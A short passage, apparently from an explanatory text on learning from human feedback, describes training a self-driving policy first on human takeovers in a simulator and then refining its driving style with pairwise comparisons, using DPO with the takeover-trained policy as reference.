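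People also rarely intervene over small faults. A passenger who finds the ride slightly jerky won't grab the wheel every few seconds, but will probably notice the difference when comparing two clips. The developer could therefore first train the driving policy on 10 to 20 minutes of takeovers in the simulator, until the car drives competently, and then adjust its style with a few hundred comparisons. With DPO, the policy trained from the takeovers could serve as the reference policy.
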